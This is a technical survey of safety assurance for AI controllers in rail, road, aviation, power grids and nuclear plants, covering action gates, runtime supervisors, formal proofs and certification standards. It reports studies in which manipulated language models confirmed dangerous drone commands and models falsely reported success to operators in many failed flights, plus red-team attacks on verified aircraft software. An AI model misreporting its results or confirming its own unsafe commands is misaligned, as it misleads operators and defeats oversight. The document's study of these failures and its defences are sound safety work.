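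How the program predicted other cars' motion mattered more than whether there was a check. When it assumed that other cars would do the most likely thing, it had more collisions than DiLu in light traffic. Only the over-approximation, which covers every motion the model allows, prevented all collisions. Adding traffic rules shortened the distance by about a quarter in light traffic, partly because many runs began with the car too close to the one ahead.

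Lin and colleagues call the result provably safe, but the proof depends on other drivers staying within the assumed accelerations and traffic rules. The car's own reachable set is also an over-approximation, which is a weakness here because the set may be non-empty and still contain no path the car could drive. Safety then depends on the trajectory planner finding a drivable path or, if it finds none, on the fail-safe trajectory.

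The language model was also the slowest part. GPT-4o (2024) took 5.56 seconds on average, and a small model on the car's computer would need about 0.67 seconds, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. There are only 12 combinations of manoeuvres, and checking them in random order was faster than querying either model. The model therefore contributes a choice among safe manoeuvres, and the check does not assess that choice.

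Some planners replace the formal check with sampled predictions. In Sun, Sun and colleagues' *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), a world model simulates a short future for each manoeuvre and a scoring program selects the safest. This does not guarantee safety, because even the safest option may be dangerous.

For drones, the check can be simpler. Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven language models to fly simulated aircraft to a point 50 kilometres away, outside a permitted zone. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 they issued the command, and a gate that compared the destination with the zone's boundary blocked it every time. With a different interface, which had no such gate, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

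Another safeguard, in which the software asked the model to confirm dangerous commands, failed because manipulated models confirmed them. The request went to the same model that had made the mistake, so the answer was not an independent check. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend sending the confirmation request to a person through a channel that the model cannot read or write to.

### What a gate on single actions misses

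If every released command leaves the grid in S, no sequence of released commands can take it out of S. Harmful sequences are still possible if the definition of S omits an important condition. Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, together carry 90. An agent opens one line, then another. Both commands pass a check of line ratings because the remaining line can carry all 90 megawatts. But a single fault on that line would now black out the customers it serves. A gate that also applied the N-1 rule would block the second command.

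Other rules concern totals or the order of actions, which the present state may not show. For example, ten commands that each disconnect 5% of the remaining demand together disconnect about 40% of the original demand. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives an example from office work, where reading an internal document and sending an e-mail are each harmless on their own, but an e-mail sent after reading a document with passwords can leak them. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on aircraft emergency procedures, checks some rules before each control moves and others only at the end, from the whole sequence. Checking at the end is enough to score a model, but it would be too late to protect an aircraft. A gate can enforce such rules if it keeps its own record, such as the demand disconnected so far or the checklist steps completed. Rafy's tests did not cover sequences of actions.

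A command can also be safe for the grid but wrong for the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that translating ordinary language into formal terms introduces errors of meaning. If the work order names line 7 and the agent asks to open line 17, the power flows may still be acceptable, in which case the gate will release the command. Line 7 would then still be live when the repair crew arrived, and the crew's only protection would be its procedure of testing the line before touching it.

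Omissions are harder to catch because there may be no command to check. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) notes that existing guard systems mainly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. An agent that ignores an overloaded line would pass that check. A refusal has a similar effect, since the overload continues until a person acts. Timing errors are a milder form of the problem. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hover for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that. The remedy is separate software with its own clock that calls the operator or starts a backup controller if a required action misses its deadline. SanDRA's fail-safe trajectory provides such a backup for a car whose model stops responding.

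Most agents in control rooms only advise, so their output never passes through a gate that checks commands. Rojas and colleagues point out that an agent can misreport a number, leave out a violation or exaggerate how reliable a result is, even when the solver was right. In the drone study, the model reported success to the operator in 62 of the 124 flights that failed. In 34 of those 62, nothing in the messages from the drone's software supported the claim.

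Software can compare every number in a report with the solver's output, as Rojas and colleagues propose. This catches a wrong voltage but not an omitted one, so the list of violated limits should go from the solver to the operator's screen without passing through the model. Engineers can also run the operator's own commands through the solver and the gate. A bad recommendation would then go through the same check as a bad command, even if the operator had accepted it without question.

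## Who verifies the trusted software, and can AI write the proofs?

The gate that blocks a language model's unsafe command is a program, and so are the train's supervisor and backup controller. They run on an operating system, which could let another program overwrite their memory or take their processor time. A mistake in any of this software can invalidate a guarantee even when its mathematics is correct, as the sign error did on the example feeder. Engineers therefore keep the trusted software small and, where they can, prove that it meets its specification.

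### Proving a short monitor

The train's supervisor has to decide whether the train can still stop within the free track. With guaranteed braking of 0.5 metres per second squared and a delay of two seconds, a train moving at v metres per second needs v² + 2v metres. A program for a small computer might store distances in whole millimetres and speeds in whole millimetres per second:

```
can_stop(d, v)
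  requires  0 ≤ v ≤ 46000
  ensures   if the result is true, then v²/1000 + 2v ≤ d
  need := v*v/1000 + 2*v + 1
  return need ≤ d
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which the calling code must guarantee, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition, which the function must then guarantee. The program adds one millimetre because its division drops the remainder, which would otherwise make the distance slightly too short.

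The precondition includes a speed limit because a 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. At 46 metres per second, v*v is 2,116,000,000, which fits. At 47 it should be 2,209,000,000, but on most processors the result wraps round to a negative number. The function would then calculate that the train needs −1,992 metres to stop, when it really needs 2,303, and would return "true" however little track was free. Tests at up to 46 metres per second would not reveal the fault.

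A program verifier checks that, for every permitted input, v*v fits in 32 bits and the postcondition holds whenever need ≤ d. Both follow from simple algebra. The verifier also rejects any calling code that could pass a speed above the permitted maximum, so the programmer has to handle that case separately, for instance by braking at once.

Loops need more help from the programmer, because the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times they will run. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each round. If a loop adds up free track sections to find d, the invariant is that the running total equals the length of the sections counted so far. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) calls such annotations a barrier to wider use, because most developers have never studied the logic behind them, and describes a tool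 in which a language model suggests the annotations.

For larger proofs, engineers use proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A small proof checker accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule.

### seL4 and the attack teams

The best-known verified operating system component is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core part of an operating system that must have full control of the processor. seL4 can keep programs in separate partitions, so that a fault in one cannot affect another. According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and a proof of about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Verifying it took 20, with 11 spent on the proof and nine on the tools for it.

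DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested such proofs against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The attackers first spent six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code, and learned to take control of it in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of its software in languages that rule out memory errors and proved, among other things, that the new software ignores any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and could not break in.

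The next round included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Its mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for verified critical code and one for Linux and unverified software. This time the attackers received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. In six weeks they neither escaped the partition nor disrupted the vehicles' operation. In one test on the quadcopter, they attacked from inside the partition during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but every flight-critical function kept working.

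In the last phase, researchers gave the helicopter a geofence monitor, which overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. They proved the monitor correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. Malware planted in a camera or by a maintenance worker could not make the helicopter leave that area. Verified partitions could also isolate a neural network from its supervisor. Nesti and colleagues used virtual machines for this.

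Fisher and colleagues put physical attacks out of scope and assumed the hardware was correct. Such assumptions can be wrong even when the proof is sound. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. When John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs, he found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler the proof did not cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware.

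The seL4 proofs are still growing. In August, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that the kernel prevents programs on 64-bit Arm processors from reading information without permission.

### Proofs written by AI

Fisher and colleagues advised engineers not to verify existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. In 2026, AI made proofs about existing code much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

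The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that the test programs, compiled for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size limit. OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives that limit as 64 megabytes, or more than 500 million bits, so no series of tests could cover every input. The proofs run to 180 million lines of Rocq. While writing them, Claude found and drafted fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

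The proofs do not cover programs with several threads, code that is loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. A library that never crashes can also still give wrong answers. Without its precondition, can_stop would pass this kind of check, because a stopping distance of −1,992 metres does not crash the program, although it could cause the train to crash.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They proved that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment. The work took 102 days, produced 1.6 million lines of proof, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

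That is far quicker than seL4, but the two proofs establish different things. The xv6 proof does not rule out information leaks between programs. It also contains no liveness property, so it does not guarantee that every program gets to run. This is a serious gap for a train's supervisor, because a backup controller that never gets processor time can't apply the brakes.

The AI may not need special software to guide it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole lemmas (intermediate theorems) to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, and got better results than with systems built for theorem proving.

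### Why nobody has to trust the AI

A proof checker checks an AI's proof, just as a gate checks an agent's proposed command. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that invented steps do no harm, because this small checker rejects an invalid proof, however long, and the AI has to try again.

A soundness bug can let a proof checker accept something false, and Lean had one in 2026. Kleppmann's view that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker is therefore a little too strong. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

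Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how its author, a mathematician, examined a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at Anthropic's request. The author's own computer soon ran out of memory, but the check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Safety assessors would need access to a similar machine to check a very large proof for themselves.

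A verified program usually relies on software outside its proof. A programmer writing on kirancodes.me had Claude run 105 million tests on a compression library verified in Lean. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the library runs on.

Proving facts about the machine code that the processor executes, as the RISC-V projects do, reduces the amount of software that must be trusted, because compiler mistakes show up in the proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for an entire Linux program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers.

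### Train brakes, track data and plant controllers

AI can also write proofs about physical control. People had to prove the cruise-control theorem in KeYmaera X before anyone could check a network against it. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write such proofs. The model analyses the problem and proposes a proof, and KeYmaera X reports where the proof fails. The model then summarises the lessons from that attempt and tries again.

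The five test problems included a train whose air brakes take time to act and a nuclear plant's cooling system. A human expert had needed three days to prove the cooling problem. GPT-5 proved all five, each within eight runs and a budget of $24, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. When the model received a full list of its failed attempts instead of the summaries, it solved only two problems. The method could also work out a control envelope for four of the five problems without a person writing it first.

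In rail signalling, AI has begun to write specifications. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on data about speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, which are transponders between the rails. Errors in these data can endanger a train even if the software is correct. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) have Claude draft rules that the data must meet, written in the mathematical language of the B method, which engineers used for line 14 of the Paris Metro. A certified solver then checks the data against each rule. Of 147 rules in the European specifications, 43 can be checked with the available trackside data, and the team has formalised 22 of those.

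The solver offers less protection here than a proof checker does, because it doesn't check whether the rules are correct. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart, which must be written as 500 because the solver works in centimetres. If Claude wrote 5 instead, the solver would correctly report that balises 5 centimetres apart obey the rule. Lecomte and Germain therefore require people to compare every rule with the clause it comes from, and this review is still under way.

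For power plants and substations, the closest work concerns programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. Tools such as PLCverif translate a controller's program and its requirements into a form that a model checker can search for violations. *SemaPLC* (2026) builds similar checks into an agent that writes controller code, and records which version of the code each verdict applies to, so that a pass doesn't carry over to code the agent has since changed.

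### What people still have to review

When AI can write proofs easily, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. People can still have much less to read. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the encryption software of the messaging app Signal. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, so people have to trust only 0.4% as much text as the agents wrote.

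Those lines need careful reading. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but not the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily assume so.

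In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) studies how to turn what a person wants into statements that a computer can check. Only the user knows the intention, so there is no independent answer to check a specification against. Experts can miss errors too. In one example, a program had to list the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers rated a specification "strong" although it required only that every listed element be shared and that none appear twice, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

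The postcondition of can_stop has the same flaw, since a function that always returned "false" would satisfy it. The specification needs a second postcondition that requires "true" whenever the free track exceeds the stopping distance by at least a millimetre.

Lahiri describes an automatic way to find such gaps. Engineers collect examples of correct behaviour, and the specification must accept all of them. A program then changes the answers in these examples, and the specification should reject the changed versions. For example, a train at 40 metres per second can stop with 2,000 metres free, so the correct answer is "true". The original postcondition also accepts "false", which reveals the gap. The check depends on the quality of its examples, and somebody has to confirm that they are correct.

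Another method is to ask the user about cases where possible interpretations give different results. Suppose a train needs 1,680 metres to stop. Its front is 1,675 metres from the end of the free track, but its position sensor, further back, is 1,685 metres away. A program that measures from the sensor would let the train continue, while one that measures from the front would brake. A signalling engineer can decide which is right without reading formal logic. In a study Lahiri cites, a tool based on such questions raised the share of AI-written programs that 15 professional developers judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Those were short benchmark programs, and Lahiri lists larger systems, concurrency and changes to existing code as open problems.

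People also have to review the world model, because no proof checker can. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal description of RISC-V processors, on which their proof relied. Engineers can at least compare a processor description with real chips by running the same programs on both. They have to measure the supervisor's braking and delay figures on real trains, in the worst conditions the railway allows. If wet rails make the braking figure wrong, can_stop will still meet its specification, but the train may not stop in time.

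## Which methods carry over between sectors?

Most methods in this field have a general part and a part that describes one kind of physical system. A proof checker is general and works equally well for trains and power grids, but the braking figure in the train's supervisor has no meaning for a grid. The table compares the sectors on six features that affect how large the system-specific part is and which methods can work at all.

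| | Rail | Road | Aviation | Power grid | Nuclear and process plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fail-safe state** | Stopped train, almost anywhere | Stopped car, in a suitable place | Only on the ground | None for the grid as a whole | Shutdown, often with continued cooling |
| **Time to react** | Seconds for braking, minutes for dispatching | About a second | Seconds to minutes | Milliseconds for voltage control, minutes for overloads | Seconds for shutdown, hours or days for cooling |
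| **Physical model** | Good, except for wheel grip | Good for the car, poor for other people | Good, except for weather and pilots' responses | Good for the network, weaker for customers' equipment | Good in normal operation, weaker in accidents |
| **Surroundings** | Mostly closed | Open | Controlled at cruising altitude, less so near the ground | Open to weather and customers' choices | Closed |
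| **Interacting parts** | One train when braking, thousands when dispatching | Dozens nearby | Usually two in a conflict | Thousands to millions | Many, but on one site |
| **Numerical limits** | Speed and distance | Speed, but not "careful driving" | Separation and altitude | Voltage, frequency and line loading | Temperature and pressure |

Rail has the advantage in almost every row. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, 2025) starts from the premise that the railway, unlike the open road, is well structured and repeatable. Roads are the hardest case, mainly because of other road users. Grids have good equations and clear limits but no safe stopped state, so proofs about a model suit them better than simple backups do.

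How similar two sectors are depends on the task. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decisions in rail, air traffic and electricity, and found rail and air traffic the most similar. That makes sense for dispatching, where people in both sectors resolve conflicts between vehicles some minutes ahead. The two have little in common for an emergency supervisor, because a train can stop but an aircraft in flight cannot.

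The time available to decide also depends on how long the action takes. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Suppose an overload will disconnect a line in 20 minutes. If a power station needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to decide on that change, but a switching action that takes one minute leaves 19 minutes. The train's margin h is the equivalent in distance. At 40 metres per second, a margin of 320 metres leaves eight seconds. There is time for a person or a language model to take part in the grid decision, but the train needs an automatic supervisor.

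### A train can stop, but a grid cannot

A train's supervisor can almost always make the train safe by braking. On most trains, the air brakes also engage automatically if the pressure fails. Designers can therefore treat any doubt, such as a missing reading or a late output, as a reason to brake, since a false alarm causes only a delay. One exception is a fire in a tunnel, where driving out is usually safer than stopping.

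A generator can protect itself by disconnecting, but the grid still has to replace its power at once. Suppose a 50-hertz grid supplies 25,000 megawatts and the spinning masses of its generators store 100,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. If a supervisor distrusts an agent that controls 2,500 megawatts of generation and disconnects all of it, the frequency starts to fall at:

> 2,500 × 50 / (2 × 100,000) = 0.625 hertz per second

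Without help from reserves, the frequency would fall to 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. At that level, automatic equipment in continental Europe starts to disconnect customers.

On 28 April 2025, disconnections contributed to a blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a cascade caused by high voltage. AI was not among the causes. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, close to the voltage at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. In 20 seconds, three groups of disconnections removed 355, 727 and 928 megawatts. Generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so losing them raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. Two seconds after the third group, the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

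Spain and Portugal's backup, automatic load shedding, activated as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it is meant for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also reduces the flow on power lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. Shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but operators had connected about 58% of their capacity and had no time to switch in the rest by hand.

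A proof based on the N-1 rule would not have covered these events. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that they "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The operator has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of disconnections supports it.

A grid's backup controller has to keep regulating the grid. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a simulated microgrid, a small grid with its own generation. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the voltage of a solar inverter. The backup is a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. The paper uses a barrier function to prove that the backup can keep the main component of the voltage within 3% of 480 volts.

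Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts the barrier function's value one step ahead and subtracts a bound on the prediction error. If the result is zero or negative, the backup takes over. The researchers tested this with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched to the backup at 492.1 volts, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the 494.4-volt limit. A supervisor that waited for a person or turned the inverter off would not have been an adequate substitute.

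This backup does not carry over even between versions of the same microgrid, because a barrier function for one configuration does not prove anything about another. Damare and colleagues derived a new function for each of three configurations, with 41 terms for the simplest and 92 for the most complex. The neural networks carried over better. When the researchers moved them between two configurations, the voltage still reached its target in every run, although it deviated 2.4 to 4.7 times as much on average.

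### Backups for aircraft, cars and reactors

An aircraft's backup must eventually land it. The level turn that Guardrails used on the F-16 keeps the aircraft within its limits, but only while the fuel lasts. For a battery-powered drone, engineers could define a margin much like the train's:

> h = E − P·d/v − E₀

A drone's energy margin is the energy left in its battery minus the energy it needs to fly to the nearest landing site and land. If a drone has 500 watt-hours left, uses 1,000 watts, flies at 20 metres per second over the ground and needs 50 watt-hours to land, its margin is 283 watt-hours when the nearest site is 12 kilometres away. If that site closes and the next is 30 kilometres away, the margin drops to 33 watt-hours. A headwind of 5 metres per second then reduces the margin to −106 watt-hours, and the drone cannot reach the site.

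The train's supervisor needs data on its brakes and the track ahead, while the drone's needs data on distant landing sites and the wind on the way. The drone's backup plan has to change during the flight, which makes it hard to prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The supervisor accepts a new command only if it can verify a safe plan for what comes after it, and otherwise continues with the last plan that passed. They applied the method to teams of robots and to simulated groups of F-16s, whose neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The supervisor still needs an accurate model of the aircraft to check each plan.

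Cars can stop, but some places are unsafe to stop in. Road engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated car should reach when it can no longer drive safely. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the concept assumes less motion means less risk. This can be wrong, for example when a car stops on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because its risk may still be above the accepted threshold. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the manoeuvre used to reach the condition might itself provoke a collision when other road users break the rules.

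A car's backup system often has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop. If that place is 600 metres ahead and the car slows to 15 metres per second, the backup must steer through traffic for 40 seconds. It needs working sensors and predictions of what other drivers will do, so it can't be nearly as simple as a train's brake command.

Nuclear reactors can shut down within seconds, but their fuel continues to produce heat, about 6.5% of full power at first and 1.5% an hour later (195 and 45 megawatts for a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts). At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three of them melted down. A reactor's backup therefore has to include days of cooling and the power to run it. Many process plants are easier to stop, though a chemical reaction can also keep producing heat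 after the controls shut off its feed.

### What engineers can reuse

Verification algorithms, proof checkers and the design that pairs a supervisor with a backup controller can move between sectors unchanged, but the world model, the specification and the backup controller itself must be changed for each sector. How well a method carries over therefore depends on how much of it consists of those three parts.

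Neural network verification carries over most widely, because a verifier works only with numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN was entered in every benchmark in the 2026 competition, including networks for collision avoidance, aircraft taxiing, traffic signs and power flow. It solved 91% of the power-flow benchmark in the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so a general tool can be useful in a sector where it was not developed.

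The specifications have little in common. For collision avoidance, they state which advice is acceptable. For power flow, they limit violations of power balance, line capacity, generator output and voltage. A Collins Aerospace network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts must meet other conditions, such as that its prediction changes in only one direction as certain readings rise.

Writing these specifications can be difficult even when the algorithm is ready. The competition's old format could not express the sines and cosines in grid equations, so the designers of the power-flow benchmark built those equations into the network under test. A new version allows nonlinear operations. Fink and colleagues warn that verification tools often support only the kinds of requirement common in the field where they were developed.

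Process plants offer an encouraging example. Fink and colleagues describe earlier work at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, on a neural controller for a cooling tower. One question was whether the network could ever command a fan speed in a certain range. The engineers used the verifier to check the opposite claim, that it never could, so a counterexample would mean that it could. This needed no new type of verifier, but it covered only the network's commands, not the resulting temperatures.

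Reachability analysis transfers less easily because it needs a model of the whole closed loop. The same tools work on a car, a drone and a pendulum, and should also work on a braking train or a heated tank. A distribution feeder with thousands of devices has far too many variables for these tools. On an open road, the result depends on what engineers assume about other drivers.

Engineers can reuse the method that trains a certificate and the verifier that checks it by applying both to the new system's equations. The certificate itself is specific to one system, so the braking function d − v²/12 has no meaning for voltage. Large grids also need assume-guarantee reasoning to connect separate proofs.

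Runtime supervision has been used in the widest range of settings, with examples on a metro, an F-16 and a microgrid. Engineers can reuse its architecture and much of the underlying software. For example, the proof that seL4 isolates programs from one another holds whether those programs fly a helicopter or regulate a voltage, provided it covers the processor and configuration. The backup takes the most work to develop. It is simplest for trains, but for grids and aircraft it may take as much work as a conventional controller.

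Action gates suit any sector where the limits are numerical, a solver can predict the result of an action, and there is time to run the solver. They can be used for grid switching, train dispatching and changes to a plant's temperature settings. A gate on a road vehicle's steering commands gives a weaker guarantee because the solver must predict how people will behave as well as the physics.

The same statistical formulas apply in every sector, but each sector needs its own data. Waymo's mileage, for example, is not evidence of how well a train detects obstacles. Statistics are most useful for road vehicles, where models are weakest and crashes are common enough to count. They are much less useful for large blackouts. The Iberian collapse was the first of its kind in Europe, so there were no earlier European cases to count.

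### Is trustworthiness one problem?

Al-Refai and colleagues argue that the trustworthiness of AI agents is "one problem observed from four vantage points". Their survey covers power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, but not railways or nuclear plants. In all four, they find language models that propose actions and conventional software that checks or carries them out. They also find the same gaps, including weak evidence about rare events and incomplete records of who or what made a decision.

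Their strongest evidence, in their view, is that four unrelated communities arrived at limited autonomy independently. The communities are less independent than that suggests, because many of their agents use similar language models with similar weaknesses. The pattern is still useful, because a power company and a drone maker can use the same methods to restrict an agent's credentials, record its actions and require those actions to pass through a gate.

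Al-Refai and colleagues' argument is weaker where it treats recovery as a shared solution for computing jobs that restart from a saved state, grid agents that undo a proposed change, and robots that switch to a safety controller. A computing job can restart after losing an hour's work. A grid agent can undo a change in a simulator, but reconnecting a generator does not reverse a cascade that has already spread, and switching a robot to a safety controller does not undo a collision.

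Al-Refai and colleagues accept that grid physics and vehicle dynamics are specific to their domains. They propose comparing domains by the consequences of an action, the response time, the availability of formal constraints, human oversight, audit records and exposed interfaces. Their list omits whether a fail-safe state exists, which matters more than most of these criteria when designing a backup controller. They do mention elsewhere that researchers rarely establish whether a safe fallback is available.

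They also want a common unit of evidence, since assessors currently cannot compare a test result for a grid agent with one for a drone. Assessors could use levels based on accident severity to judge whether two agents need equally strong evidence, but not to convert one agent's evidence into the other's. Mussi and colleagues reach a similar position after working with grid, rail and air-traffic operators. They found many shared features in how people make decisions, but describe each infrastructure as "intrinsically different".

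The way engineers organise assurance carries over between sectors, but the guarantees themselves do not. A shared framework could require every sector to state what its backup does, how long it can keep the system safe and what it depends on. A railway could answer with a braking curve and a measured figure for braking on wet rails. A grid operator would have to show that its backup can handle both low frequency and high voltage, with enough reserve power for each.

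## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

A railway that presents a braking curve and a wet-rail measurement still has to convince a regulator that this evidence is enough. Regulators often judge such evidence by functional safety standards, which set requirements for equipment that people rely on to prevent accidents. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and the rail, process and car industries have their own versions of it.

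### Hazards and integrity levels

The work begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt people, estimate the frequency and severity of each, and decide how much of that risk a protective function must remove. That amount determines the function's safety integrity level, or SIL. IEC 61508 sets one range of failure rates for functions that act only in emergencies and another for functions that work continuously.

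| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose an ordinary controller regulates the temperature of a chemical reactor, and a separate shutdown function cuts off the feed if the reactor overheats. Under IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, engineers must assume that the controller fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the company tolerates an explosion at most once in 20,000 years, the shutdown function may fail no more than once in about 1,750 times it is needed, so it must meet SIL 3.

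Because the standard lets engineers claim so little risk reduction from the ordinary controller, that controller could be a neural network, as long as the shutdown function is independent of it. The network's failure rate would still affect how reliable the shutdown function must be. If the network overheated the reactor once a year, the shutdown function could fail at most once in every 20,000 times it was needed. That would require SIL 4, a level engineers should avoid needing under IEC 61511.

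Hardware fails at random as it wears out, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from data on components. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake, and under the 3/N rule, testing cannot show that software meets the strictest targets. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development methods for software. It grades each technique for each safety integrity level (SIL), and engineers who omit a "highly recommended" technique must justify their alternative. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. It advises against using AI to correct faults above SIL 1.

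### From a requirement to a line of code

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has five levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). For critical software, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code for those, and record the links so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to its code and back. In the train's supervisor, for example, a reviewer can trace "the train must be able to stop within the free track" to the comparison `need ≤ d`. The developers' tests must also execute all the code. If a line never runs, either a test is missing or the program does something that no requirement calls for.

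A network's weights offer no such trail. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that measuring test coverage does not help either. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while showing how the network responds to only one situation.

Formal proof can restore part of the traceability between requirements and a neural network. A proof can show that the whole network meets a requirement such as "Never advise 'clear of conflict' with an intruder directly ahead" without explaining any single weight. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets a precedent by letting developers of conventional software replace some tests with proofs. But a list of proved properties does not rule out unintended behavior, which DO-178C's structural coverage requirement was meant to reveal.

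### A safety case with one proof in it

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Suppose a railway wants a neural network to drive trains on one line, under the supervisor described earlier. The main claim is that no train will pass the end of its free track.

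| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers every likely cause of an overrun | Review by drivers, signallers and brake engineers, and records of past incidents |
| The supervisor brakes in time if the train can slow by 0.3 m/s² after a two-second delay | Formal proof |
| The train runs the program that the proof covers | Proof about the machine code, and checks at installation |
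| The brakes achieve the assumed figures | Tests on wet and leaf-covered rails, and maintenance records |
| The supervisor receives the correct speed and free distance | Approval of the signalling system, and sensor tests |
| The network cannot bypass the supervisor | Wiring inspection, and tests with deliberate faults |
| These claims stay true in service | Monitoring of wheel slip, with a rule for when to reduce speed |

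The proof supports one of the seven claims. The railway also needs an estimate of how often trains will overrun. If the supervisor has to brake once in 1,000 hours, and the brakes perform worse than assumed in one in a million of those stops, overruns from this cause occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 4. The network affects only how often the supervisor has to brake, which a few thousand hours of testing can establish.

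Multiplying the two numbers assumes they are independent. A network that tends to brake late on slippery rails would need the supervisor most often when the brakes are weakest, so the true rate would be higher than the product. An assessor has to look for such connections, because the proof does not reveal them.

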